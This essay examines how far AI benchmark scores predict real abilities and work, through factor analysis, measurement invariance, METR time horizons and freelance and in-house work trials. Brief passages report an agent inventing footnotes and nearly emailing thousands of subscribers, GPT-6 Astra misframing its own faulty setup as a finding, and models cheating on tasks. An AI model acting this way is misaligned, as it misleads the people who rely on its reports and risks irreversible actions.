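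Neither the drop nor the remaining correlation settles whether there is a general ability. If a general ability has been improving year by year, subtracting the trend removes part of it along with everything else that changed. The remaining correlation could still come from shared elements of the kind Thomson described.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as models have specialised. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variation fell from 92% among eight models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. Four models can differ along at most three dimensions, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variation whatever the scores were. The newest models also scored close to full marks on some of the tests, which leaves little variation to correlate. When Krakauer added the models one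 at a time in order of release, the share stayed above 90%. The data are compatible with specialisation but provide little evidence of it.

### What the factor can predict

A statistical summary can be useful for prediction even if it isn't a cause. If scores on 11 benchmarks are correlated, a model's results on 10 allow a good guess at the 11th. Zhu tested how far this holds in a public ranking from July 2026, asking whether the four of its 12 benchmarks that imitate paid work measure anything the other eight miss. These four include tasks such as professional assignments and customer service at a bank.

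Zhu's test of structure suggested that the four work benchmarks do not form a factor of their own. Zhu kept a factor only if it accounted for more variation than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. Only one factor met this criterion, both before and after the adjustment for release date.

To test prediction, Zhu removed one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation in the work benchmarks, and three factors estimated from the same scores accounted for 81%. The improvement is small, but the interval for the reduction in error excluded zero. So the benchmarks contain some information that is lost in a single number, even though no second factor passed the rule.

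That result held for linear methods, which add up weighted inputs. With methods that build decision trees, the single average predicted better than the three factors. The linear methods were more accurate overall, which is a reason to prefer their results, but Zhu's plan had not specified a method in advance. With the linear methods, the three factors also helped to predict most of the other eight benchmarks, so the extra information is not specific to tests of work. When predicting each work benchmark, Zhu kept the other three among the predictors, so the result does not show how well academic tests alone would predict performance on work benchmarks.

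The 77% is good support for a modest use of the general factor. A buyer comparing general-purpose models like those in the ranking can average a model's existing scores to guess how it would do on a similar benchmark it hasn't been tested on. Zhu advises comparing models released at about the same time, because much of the difference between old and new models correlates with release date. These averages predict only other benchmark scores, and predicting finished work would need results from outside the tests.

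The prediction also applies only to models like those it was based on. Zhu's 96 configurations were versions of leading models that had taken all 12 tests, and most leading developers train their models on broadly similar material for a similar range of uses. If a company trained a small model on mathematics alone, its mathematics scores would place it high on the general factor, and a law score predicted from that position would probably be far too high. Even if people's scores on the same tests also gave one dominant factor, researchers could not apply the models' factor to people without first showing measurement invariance, meaning that the tests relate to the ability in the same way in both groups.

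## Human intelligence tests given to machines

Researchers and companies often give language models tests that were made for people, then report that a model outscored most human candidates. Readers use what they know about people with that score to judge what else the model can do. That judgement is sound only if measurement invariance holds between people and models, meaning that the test measures the same abilities in the same way in both.

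### Why a short test works on people

In one common test item, an examiner reads out a string of digits and the test-taker repeats them backwards. Hardly anyone needs this skill in daily life, but people who can reverse longer strings also tend to do better at reading, arithmetic and reasoning. A few minutes of this testing therefore helps the examiner estimate abilities that would take much longer to observe.

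Publishers give human intelligence tests to a large sample of people, whose results become the norms. A common scale sets the sample's average at 100 and its standard deviation at 15. A person one standard deviation above the average scores 115, higher than about 84% of people. Norms show only how a person compares with other people. To learn what a score predicts, psychologists have spent decades comparing people's scores with their later results at school and work.

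In people, scores on intelligence tests are linked to other abilities. A one-line computer program, by contrast, can reverse a million digits, far above any human norm, but it can't read or reason. Language models have a much wider range of abilities than that program, and their scores on different benchmarks are correlated. Still, a model with a high score on a human test may lack other abilities that people with the same score usually have.

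Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, compare giving a language model a psychological test with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot is dead. They argue that researchers should not treat a score on a human test as strong evidence that a model has a human trait, and should instead develop tests for AI systems.

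### Equal scores and unequal abilities

A simple model of a test score is

X = α + λθ + ε

where X is the score and θ is the test-taker's ability. The intercept α is the average score of test-takers whose ability is zero on the chosen scale. The loading λ is the number of points that the score rises for each extra unit of ability, and ε is random error. Measurement invariance holds if test-takers of equal ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to:

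F(X | θ, g) = F(X | θ)

Here F is the distribution of scores and g is the group, such as people or models.

Suppose that a person and a model both score 70, and ignore the error. The ability behind the score depends on the intercept and loading in each group:

| Group | Intercept | Loading | Score | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 10 | 70 | 2 |
| Models, if the loading is lower | 50 | 5 | 70 | 4 |
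| Models, if the intercept is also higher | 65 | 5 | 70 | 1 |

The intercept for models might be higher because they saw many similar items in training. Anyone who applied the human figures to the model would conclude that its ability was 2 in every case.

Nobody can observe θ, so researchers check invariance indirectly. They give several items to people and models and estimate each item's loading and intercept in each group. If an item depends strongly on the ability in people but weakly in models, invariance fails. If only the intercepts differ, researchers can still compare one model with another, but they can't say whether a model has more of the ability than a person.

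### Tests of personality and attitudes

Sühr and colleagues checked whether a personality questionnaire measures the same traits in GPT-4 as in people. On one item, respondents rate how far they agree that they are "inventive" and find clever ways to do things. Among 470 people, this item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so that trait accounted for about 36% of the variation in answers (0.60²). In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait accounted for only about 6%. In those runs, the item had almost the same loading on neuroticism, which it is not supposed to measure.

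The weak point of this comparison is that it treats 100 runs of one model as 100 individuals. The runs differ only because the model picks its words partly at random, and on 18 of the 60 items it gave the same answer every time. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating one model as a population is disputable. They add that earlier studies that created variation in other ways, such as telling the model to play different people, did not find invariance either.

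A model with no personality can still get average scores that look human on this personality questionnaire. People's averages lie near the middle of its 1-to-5 scale. About half the items are worded in the opposite direction, and the scoring reverses the answers to them. A program that always answered 4 would therefore score 4 on about half the items and 2 on the rest, for an average of about 3.

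If a questionnaire measures an attitude, its scores should predict behaviour. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and morality, then set them tasks in which the same attitudes might appear. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted stereotyped words that can affect hiring. The models also recommended neighbourhoods to users who differed only in race, and gave advice on moral dilemmas.

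Most models answered reworded items about as consistently as a group of 150 people did, but many answers changed when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test. Scores on the tests were related much as they are in people, with a correlation of 0.47 between sexism and racism. This is weak evidence, because a correlation across 17 models must be nearly 0.5 to reach the usual threshold for significance, and the tests share a format, which can itself produce a correlation.

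Scores did not predict what the models did in the tasks. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so models with less prejudiced answers tended to show more bias in the tasks. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement such as "Women are too easily offended" may trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. Only 16 of the models could do the tasks, and the study used only one task for each attitude, so other tasks might give different correlations. But a developer who relied on the sexism questionnaire could release a biased model believing it was fair.

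Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 models. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation in scores, although the questionnaires covered subjects as different as empathy and the need for certainty. This dimension partly reflected how readily a model claims to have feelings and bodily sensations, and partly its tendency to give socially acceptable answers. One model might therefore score higher on empathy than another simply because it is more willing to say it feels things. This explanation is incomplete, because all the properties that human raters judged, including these two, explained only 22.1% of the differences in how items related to the dimension.

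These results are about how models describe themselves, so they don't settle whether cognitive tests work on models. A model can deny a prejudice and still show it when writing a letter. A cognitive test requires the model to do a task rather than describe itself, so a right answer is an example of the performance that interests the tester, though it's still unclear what else that answer predicts.

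### *A Definition of AGI*

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use human cognitive tests to define artificial general intelligence (AGI). By this they mean an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of factor analyses of people's test scores. Most major intelligence tests now follow the theory. Ten broad abilities count for 10 points each:

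| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Finding the rule in a new puzzle | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reordering a list held in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
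| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Mentally rotating a shape | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reacting quickly to a picture | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Within each ability, a system earns points by reaching pass marks. More than 95% on GSM8K is enough for both arithmetic points, as long as the model has not memorised the problems. One part of reasoning is tested with matrix puzzles, in which the test-taker works out the missing pattern in a grid. A system gets no points for scoring below the median person, 1 point from the 50th percentile and 2 points from the 90th. It takes the puzzles once in words and once in pictures, for up to 4 points in total. Many other parts have only example questions, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect graders to use the best tests available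 and their own judgement. Two graders could therefore give the same system different totals.

Earning half the points may not mean that half the work toward AGI is done, because nothing in the scoring makes the points equally hard to earn. Khoja, who helped write the definition, and Hiscott (2025) nevertheless say in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that the framework suggests "we're already halfway to AGI". Hendrycks and colleagues set 100% at the level of a highly proficient person who has mastered every area tested. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, describes it as the human level, but someone at the 80th percentile on the matrix puzzles would get 2 of the 4 points, so many well-educated adults would fall short of 100%.

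The scores are also out of date. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% score is not an estimate for the leading models of late 2026.

### The case for a human template

Hendrycks and colleagues base their evaluation on human intelligence because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, and because psychologists already have tests that separate its parts. They test the parts separately because a system's strength in one can hide its weakness in another. For instance, a model that keeps no lasting memories can reread a long record of its earlier work, but they argue that this takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated information.

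In people, reasoning tests strongly predict results on other cognitive tests. Hendrycks and colleagues say this may not be true of AI, so they give reasoning no more weight than hearing in the total score. They also say the total does not directly predict how much work AI will automate. They recommend publishing all ten scores behind the total, since a system that scored 90% overall but had no long-term memory would be badly impaired.

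Even without measurement invariance, the ten scores show which tasks a system can do. But invariance is necessary for treating GPT-5's 7 out of 10 as an amount of the reasoning ability that people have, or for expecting the model to do whatever a person with that score could do.

### Objections to the definition

Even a plain record of tasks needs a rule about which aids a system may use, and the framework's rule is hard to defend. It excludes looking things up in stored documents as a workaround for poor memory. But GPT-5 was tested in a mode that lets it write out its reasoning before answering some questions, which also uses a strength to make up for a weakness. The amount of computation a workaround needs can't be the reason for excluding it, because writing out long reasoning also takes a lot of computation.

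The rule also means that a system could fail the definition and still do everything an educated adult does. For example, a model might file notes on every conversation and reliably find the right one months later, but if graders count the notes as an outside aid, it gets no points for storing memories. A score of 100% might then be good evidence of general intelligence, but a lower score would be poor evidence that a system lacks it. Giving the model a month-long project would test more directly whether notes are good enough.

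Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up the ten scores, because a high score in one area then makes up for a complete failure in another. Fourati replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ)/10)^(1/p)

where s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores as percentages. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more, and as p approaches 0 the formula gives the geometric mean. Fourati averages the results from p = −1 to p = 1. GPT-5 drops from 58%, the total in an earlier version of the definition, to 24%, and GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%.

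The size of the drop depends on how the formula treats a zero. GPT-5 has a zero for long-term memory storage, which would make its geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number and gets 16%. With 1% in place of the zero, the current scores would give a geometric mean of about 39%. Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on a hard reasoning benchmark, but percentages on unrelated scales can be close by coincidence. The objection to plain addition is still good, and Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept it when they ask people to publish all ten scores.

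*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Reddy, 2025) argues more broadly that the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory cannot apply to language models at all. Reddy tested models on four of the abilities the theory describes and marked the answers in two ways. A program checked whether each answer exactly matched the expected one, and a language model judged whether it was right in substance. On the knowledge test, every model scored 100% from the program and between 25% and 62% from the judge.

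Reddy takes this as proof that human tests don't fit machines, but faulty marking is a more likely explanation. Answers that exactly match the key should also satisfy a judge. Reddy's own example shows the opposite pattern, where a correct but wordy answer about the capital of France fails the exact match but passes the judge. The abstract also reports both near-zero and perfect exact-match scores on knowledge. The IQ figures are no more reliable. Claude 3 Opus gets an IQ of 85 and GPT-4 gets 99, although the judge gave Claude 3 Opus higher marks on all four abilities.

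The paper states its "theorems" without proving them. Theorem 1 is that the general factor in language models depends on such things as training data and architecture, and has nothing in common with the general factor in people. For the "Impossibility Theorem", the paper calculates that if eight models guessed on 50 questions, with even odds on each, the chance of them all getting full marks would be about 10⁻¹²⁰. This shows only that the models weren't guessing at random. By the same reasoning, any test on which eight good students got full marks would be invalid.

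### Neuropsychological tests

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, provide better evidence about where people and models differ. They gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people:

- Raven's Progressive Matrices, the best-known set of matrix puzzles;
- a test of spatial working memory, in which the test-taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes already ruled out;
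- the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test-taker sorts cards by an unstated rule, such as colour, and has to notice from feedback when the rule changes.

When the tests were in text, the best models did as well as people or better. Models did worse with pictures, but on the matrices people did better with them. In an earlier study people solved 81.4% of the picture matrices, while the small groups who tried the new text versions solved about 44%. Whether models or people look better at abstract reasoning therefore depends partly on the format.

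People and models also failed the memory test for different reasons. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves, so their mistakes came mostly from forgetting what they had done. The models always had that record, because they otherwise had no access to their earlier moves, yet several still scored close to zero on the hardest picture version. A low score that suggests forgetfulness in a person would therefore have a different cause in a model.

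Haznitrama and colleagues then checked whether the versions that were hard for people were also hard for each model. The typical correlation between two people was 0.79. Gemini 3 Pro's correlation with the human pattern was also 0.79, and GPT-5's was 0.72. For the other eight models, the correlation was near zero or negative. Measurement invariance would lead us to expect a shared order of difficulty, so these results are modest evidence for comparing Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 with people. They are based on only 11 people and, judging from the reported p-values, about ten versions of the tests.

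The results are weaker evidence on whether Raven's matrices predict as much in models as they do in people. Scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks, but with ten models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The average across all three neuropsychological tests correlated much more strongly with the benchmarks, at 0.86.

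### Evidence for reading a machine's score like a person's

Before claiming that a model's score of 115 on a reasoning test means what 115 means for a person, a developer has to decide which models the claim covers. Sühr and colleagues note that many of the about 4,500 models in a public ranking are versions of a few originals, so they are not 4,500 independent cases. The developer could use models that companies trained separately and limit the claim to models of that kind.

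People and models would then take the same new items, with the same access to notes and tools. The developer would compare the loadings and intercepts in the two groups, and check whether the same items are hard for both. Estimating loadings reliably would take many more than ten separately trained models. With too few, the developer can only make rough checks, such as comparing the items' order of difficulty in the two groups.

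The score also has to predict the same things for models as it does for people. Suppose that people who score 15 points higher on the reasoning test typically get 8 more marks in an exam after a short course on an unfamiliar subject. The developer could give models the same course and exam. If models get about the same exam marks as people with equal reasoning scores, the developer can interpret the models' scores as it would a person's when predicting how well they will learn the course. If models with higher reasoning scores get higher exam marks, but their marks differ from those of people with the same reasoning scores, the test needs separate norms for models. If reasoning scores and exam marks are unrelated among models, a reasoning score of 115 doesn't help predict how well a model will learn the course.

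Success with one exam would not justify every other expectation people have of someone who scores 115 on an intelligence test. The developer would have to check other outcomes separately and repeat the comparison when companies change how they train their models.

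## From test scores to work outside the test

An employer usually cares more about whether a model will do the job than about how it compares with people on a reasoning test. In Kane's chain, extrapolation is the step from a test score to work outside the test. To check that step, a researcher needs a criterion, which is an outcome people care about, such as the share of a company's invoices that a model gets right.

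The researcher collects test scores for several models, measures the criterion for the same models and works out how the two are related. To test that relation, the researcher then uses it to predict the criterion for models and tasks that were not used to find it.

Suppose four models score 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on the 500 word problems, and prepare 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of a company's invoices correctly. The correlation is a perfect 1, yet every score is 30 points higher than the model's accuracy on invoices. The company can use the scores to choose the best of the four, but if it takes them at face value it will greatly underestimate how many invoices will be wrong. Once it knows the relation, it can subtract 30 and predict 65% for a fifth model that scores 95%. If that model gets only 45% of invoices right, perhaps because its developer trained it heavily on word problems, then the relation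 does not hold for every new model, which the company could not have learned from the correlation among the first four.

Such checks are rare in benchmark papers, as Bean and colleagues found, and Zhu's study predicted only other benchmark scores.

### How a job differs from a benchmark

The invoices differ from the word problems in several ways at once:

| | 500 word problems | A company's invoices |
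|---|---|---|
| Goal | The question states what to find | Customers expect layouts and discounts that nobody wrote down |
| Scoring | A program compares one number with a key | Staff and customers have to accept the whole document |
| Context | The problem contains every fact | Prices are in old emails, and two of them conflict |
| Length | A few steps | A month of orders, in which an early error affects later invoices |
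| Cost of a mistake | One lost mark | A refund, or a lost customer |

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that this gap is hard to avoid. Developers want benchmarks they can run quickly, often and automatically, which limits them to tidy tasks with a clear end. Even GDPval, an expensive OpenAI benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations, may have the same problem. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it soon after its release, while AI's effects on the economy remained small.

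The article's author, Anson Ho, then gave AI agents three tasks from Epoch AI's own work: rebuilding an interactive web page for an economic model, writing an article from supplied data, and copying a finished article to two websites. None of the results was good enough to use. The copying, about two hours of dull work for a person, went worst. One agent invented the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the draft to more than ten thousand subscribers. Three tasks tried with early 2026 models can't support a general conclusion, but the copying task is a good example of work that looks too easy to put in a benchmark.

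### METR's time horizon

METR tries to make scores easier to relate to work by expressing them in hours of human labour. It obtains a model's time horizon in four steps:

1. It collects tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning, that a program can score.
2. It times skilled people on the tasks, or estimates how long they would take.
3. It runs the model on the tasks and records which attempts succeed.
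4. It fits a curve of success against human time and finds the length at which the chance of success is 50%.

One way to write the curve is

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the logistic curve of item response theory, with the logarithm of human time in the place of an item's difficulty.

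Suppose that a model solves 16 of 20 tasks that take people one hour, and 4 of 20 tasks that take people 16 hours. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. The formula makes these odds equal to (h/t)ᵏ, so

hᵏ = 4 and (h/16)ᵏ = 1/4

Dividing the first equation by the second gives 16ᵏ = 16, so k is 1 and h is 4, which means the model has a time horizon of four hours. It fails half of the tasks of that length, so it is far from reliable on them. On the same curve, the chance of success reaches 99% only when a task would take a person about two and a half minutes, although 40 tasks provide little evidence about that end of the curve.

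The result depends on how long the tasks take people. If the long tasks really take eight hours instead of 16, the same successes and failures give a time horizon of 2.8 hours. This matters for the real figures. When METR published *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision of the original method, it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The other times were estimates.

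According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), by a METR researcher, the longest time horizon METR had measured by mid-January 2026 was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. A month later, the same researcher thought that January's forecasts of software progress were much too cautious. METR later measured 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as failure. The interval around that figure is wide, partly because there are too few long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original figures took people eight hours or less.

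The trend has changed less than the individual estimates. In the original data, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. When METR combined its revised estimates with the old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the doubling time was again 196 days. The two trends agree partly because they share their earliest data points. METR also found the trend somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

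The number supports the claim that a model succeeds about half the time on self-contained, automatically scored software tasks of a certain length. METR warns against reading it as the time a model can work unsupervised, or as a figure that applies to every kind of work. The people METR timed to measure task length were contractors, and an employee who knows a company's code may do the same task much faster.

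The horizon can be far shorter for other kinds of task. Epoch AI cites METR's finding that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. At the larger ratio, a five-hour horizon becomes three minutes. Yet the horizon on those tasks was growing at about the same rate, doubling roughly twice a year. Extrapolating from software to computer use would therefore have given about the right rate of progress but overstated the horizon by a factor of at least 40.

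A model's success rate does not always fall as tasks get longer. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that models were no less successful on projects that took professionals longer. Transcribing music is quick for a skilled person, but the models still could not do it. They finished some digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours. If a model completes 16% of both short and long projects, no horizon h describes its performance.

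### Work that people would accept

Work that passes an automatic test may not satisfy a client, and several studies have compared the two outcomes. In March 2026, METR did so for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to public programs. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a program, reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written for three of the projects. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. Human contributors can normally revise their work after comments, but the agents could not, so the study probably understates how much of their code would eventually have been usable.

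The Remote Labor Index uses human judgement for its main result. Evaluators compare an AI's work on 240 paid freelance projects with the work a professional produced for each. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent reached 2.5% (six projects) when the index first appeared, and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% (38 projects) in results from July 2026, less than a year later. Each project could run for up to 24 hours, and a second agent criticised the first one's work so the first could improve it. A rushed test is therefore unlikely to explain the low rate, although the agents could not ask the client questions.

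The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until its acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%, then applied it to two models that the judge had not seen:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it overstated the newer models' success by a factor of two to three. As in the invented invoice example, a relation that fitted the old models failed on the new ones, and only the order held. One cause is that judging the work takes some of the same skills as doing it. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator along with a crude 3D model, and a judge has to open the 3D model in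 design software to notice that it is crude.

Epoch AI later expanded Ho's trial into a larger study of its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee. Each got one attempt at each task and no help.

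In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra performed best. On average, the two models' work met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. A manager would still have rejected every piece or sent it back, and the unmet 35% may include the harder requirements. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

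The 65% figure excludes a basic chart-making task, which Hong and colleagues removed from the study because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If a study drops tasks once models can do them, its average will understate how much of the job has been automated.

In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six newer models, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for employees. Two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the best general benchmark results then available were not enough to predict acceptable work at one research organisation. Other employers set different tasks and standards, and some may accept work that Epoch AI would send back.

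### Whether AI saves people time

All of these studies test a model working alone, but many employers want to know how much faster their staff would work with AI. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned whether developers could use AI tools on each task. The developers had expected the tools to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took them 19% longer with AI than without it. Afterwards they still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, so users' impressions are a poor measure of how much AI speeds up their work.

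That result is now out of date because the tools have improved so much. In a follow-up that began later in 2025, METR estimated that developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Developers new to the study took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because some developers would not take part if it meant working without AI, and others withheld the tasks for which they most wanted it. Because wide use of the tools had made a fair comparison hard to run, METR began redesigning the experiment.

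A model that solves half of a set of programming tasks alone could still slow down an expert who has to write the instructions, wait, and check code in a familiar project. Anyone predicting time saved needs to allow for those steps, which a benchmark score doesn't measure. The first trial therefore doesn't prove that coding benchmarks were misleading, although people sometimes cite it as proof.

### Predicting success from what a task demands

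A company can't run a trial for every task it might give to a model. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, propose a way to predict success on a task no one has yet tried. Like METR, they rate tasks by difficulty and look for the point at which a model succeeds half the time, but they use 18 scales instead of one.

Eleven of the scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and picking out relevant information. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The last two rate how long a task would take a competent person and how unusual it is, which helps to allow for memorised answers. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more, with a written description and three examples for every level. GPT-4o used these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks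 in 20 benchmarks. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the levels five people agreed on.

Zhou and colleagues then build a profile of the model's abilities. For each scale, they select the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other, plot the model's success against the level of demand and fit a logistic curve. The model's ability on that scale is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences.

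Unlike an average score, this ability score should stay much the same when the mix of questions changes. Llama got 62% of the selected science questions right. Adding many copies of the hardest ones would push that average below 40%, but Llama's success rate at each difficulty level would not change, so neither would its ability score. Unlike a factor score, the ability score also doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

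Suppose the model that solved 450 of the 500 word problems has an ability of 5 in quantitative reasoning and 3 in picking out relevant information. A word problem demands levels 2 and 1, so the model will probably solve it. Preparing an invoice from a folder of conflicting emails demands levels 2 and 4, so the model will probably fail. The profile shows that the weakness is in picking out relevant information, not in arithmetic.

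For more exact predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical program for each of 15 models. Each program took a question's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, and estimated the chance that the model would answer correctly. They compared this approach with two programs that worked from the question's text, a fine-tuned language model and a simpler method that represents words as numbers. The table gives the AUC of each program's predictions, averaged with more weight on the stronger models. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, as would always predicting the model's average score.

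| Questions to predict | Rated demands | Fine-tuned language model | Word method |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings are no better than the language model at separating successes from failures. They gain an advantage as the questions become less familiar, which is when an employer most needs a prediction. The predicted chances of success are also close to the observed rates, with an average error of about 1 point on familiar tasks and 4 points on unfamiliar benchmarks.

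With an AUC of 0.75, the program still misranks one in four pairs of questions in which the model got one right and the other wrong. The AUC fell most for models that reason at length before they answer. For OpenAI's o1, it fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unfamiliar benchmarks, while for GPT-4o, which answers directly, it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. The leading models of late 2026 all reason at length, so the o1 figure is probably the better guide to how the 2025 version of the program would do on them. Zhou and colleagues blame the drop on a lack of very hard questions and on combinations of demands missing from the 20 benchmarks. More varied questions might fix both problems.

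A larger limit is that every outcome in the study is an automatically marked answer to a text question. The scales do not cover images, navigation or robots, and the benchmarks contain few tasks that require a model to act, watch the result and adapt. Nobody has shown that the profiles predict whether a client will accept a design or a maintainer will accept a repair. The Remote Labor Index would be a good place to test this, since it already has human verdicts on several models.

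### Progress and level

One reading of this evidence is that benchmarks are a fairly good guide to broad progress. Models with higher general scores have also tended to do better work. GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index in October 2026 and first place in Epoch AI's study of its own work. Open models, which trail on many benchmarks, struggled in that study even with well-defined tasks. The success rate on freelance projects rose sixfold in under a year, while benchmark scores were also rising fast.

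On the second reading, benchmarks overstate what models can do in open-ended work, and the gap may be growing. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Developers can train a model on millions of problems that a program marks, but they have no equally easy way to mark a research plan. If the gap is growing, a correction worked out on last year's models, such as subtracting 30 points, will be too small for this year's.

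The two readings are compatible, because the first is mostly about order and direction and the second is about level. They lead to different forecasts only if the gap keeps growing, and the studies so far can't show whether it will. Epoch AI's October and November tests were only a few weeks apart, and the Remote Labor Index started so close to zero that a sixfold rise still leaves five in six projects undone.

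Economic statistics are ambiguous evidence of what models can do. Small effects on output or employment could mean that benchmarks overstate capability, as Epoch AI suspected of GDPval, or that firms are slow to change how they work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect human and organisational change to determine how soon these effects appear, even as capabilities improve quickly. A model could then be fully able to do a job for years before the statistics showed it. Judging finished work directly, as the freelance evaluators and Epoch AI's staff did, avoids this ambiguity because the result does not depend on whether any firm has adopted the model.

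## From failure on a test to lack of a capability

The two best models in Epoch AI's study of its own work produced nothing a manager would have accepted without changes, but they had only one attempt at each task and no help. They might have produced acceptable work with a second attempt, a longer brief or comments from an editor.

A success supports a firmer conclusion than a failure does. If a model proves a theorem and a proof checker accepts the proof, the model can prove that theorem under those conditions, at least once, and no later failure changes that. A failure shows only that one procedure did not produce a success. A system can do a task if some way of running it works, so one example is enough to show that it can. The claim that it cannot do the task covers every way of running it, including those that nobody has tried.

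A single success is weaker evidence of a capability when luck could have produced it. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a program that picks every word at random. It would eventually answer any question correctly, but nobody would say it can do arithmetic. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore sorts tasks by a model's chance of success within a fixed computing budget. Tasks with a chance close to zero are out of reach, and those with a chance above a chosen threshold count as reliable capabilities.

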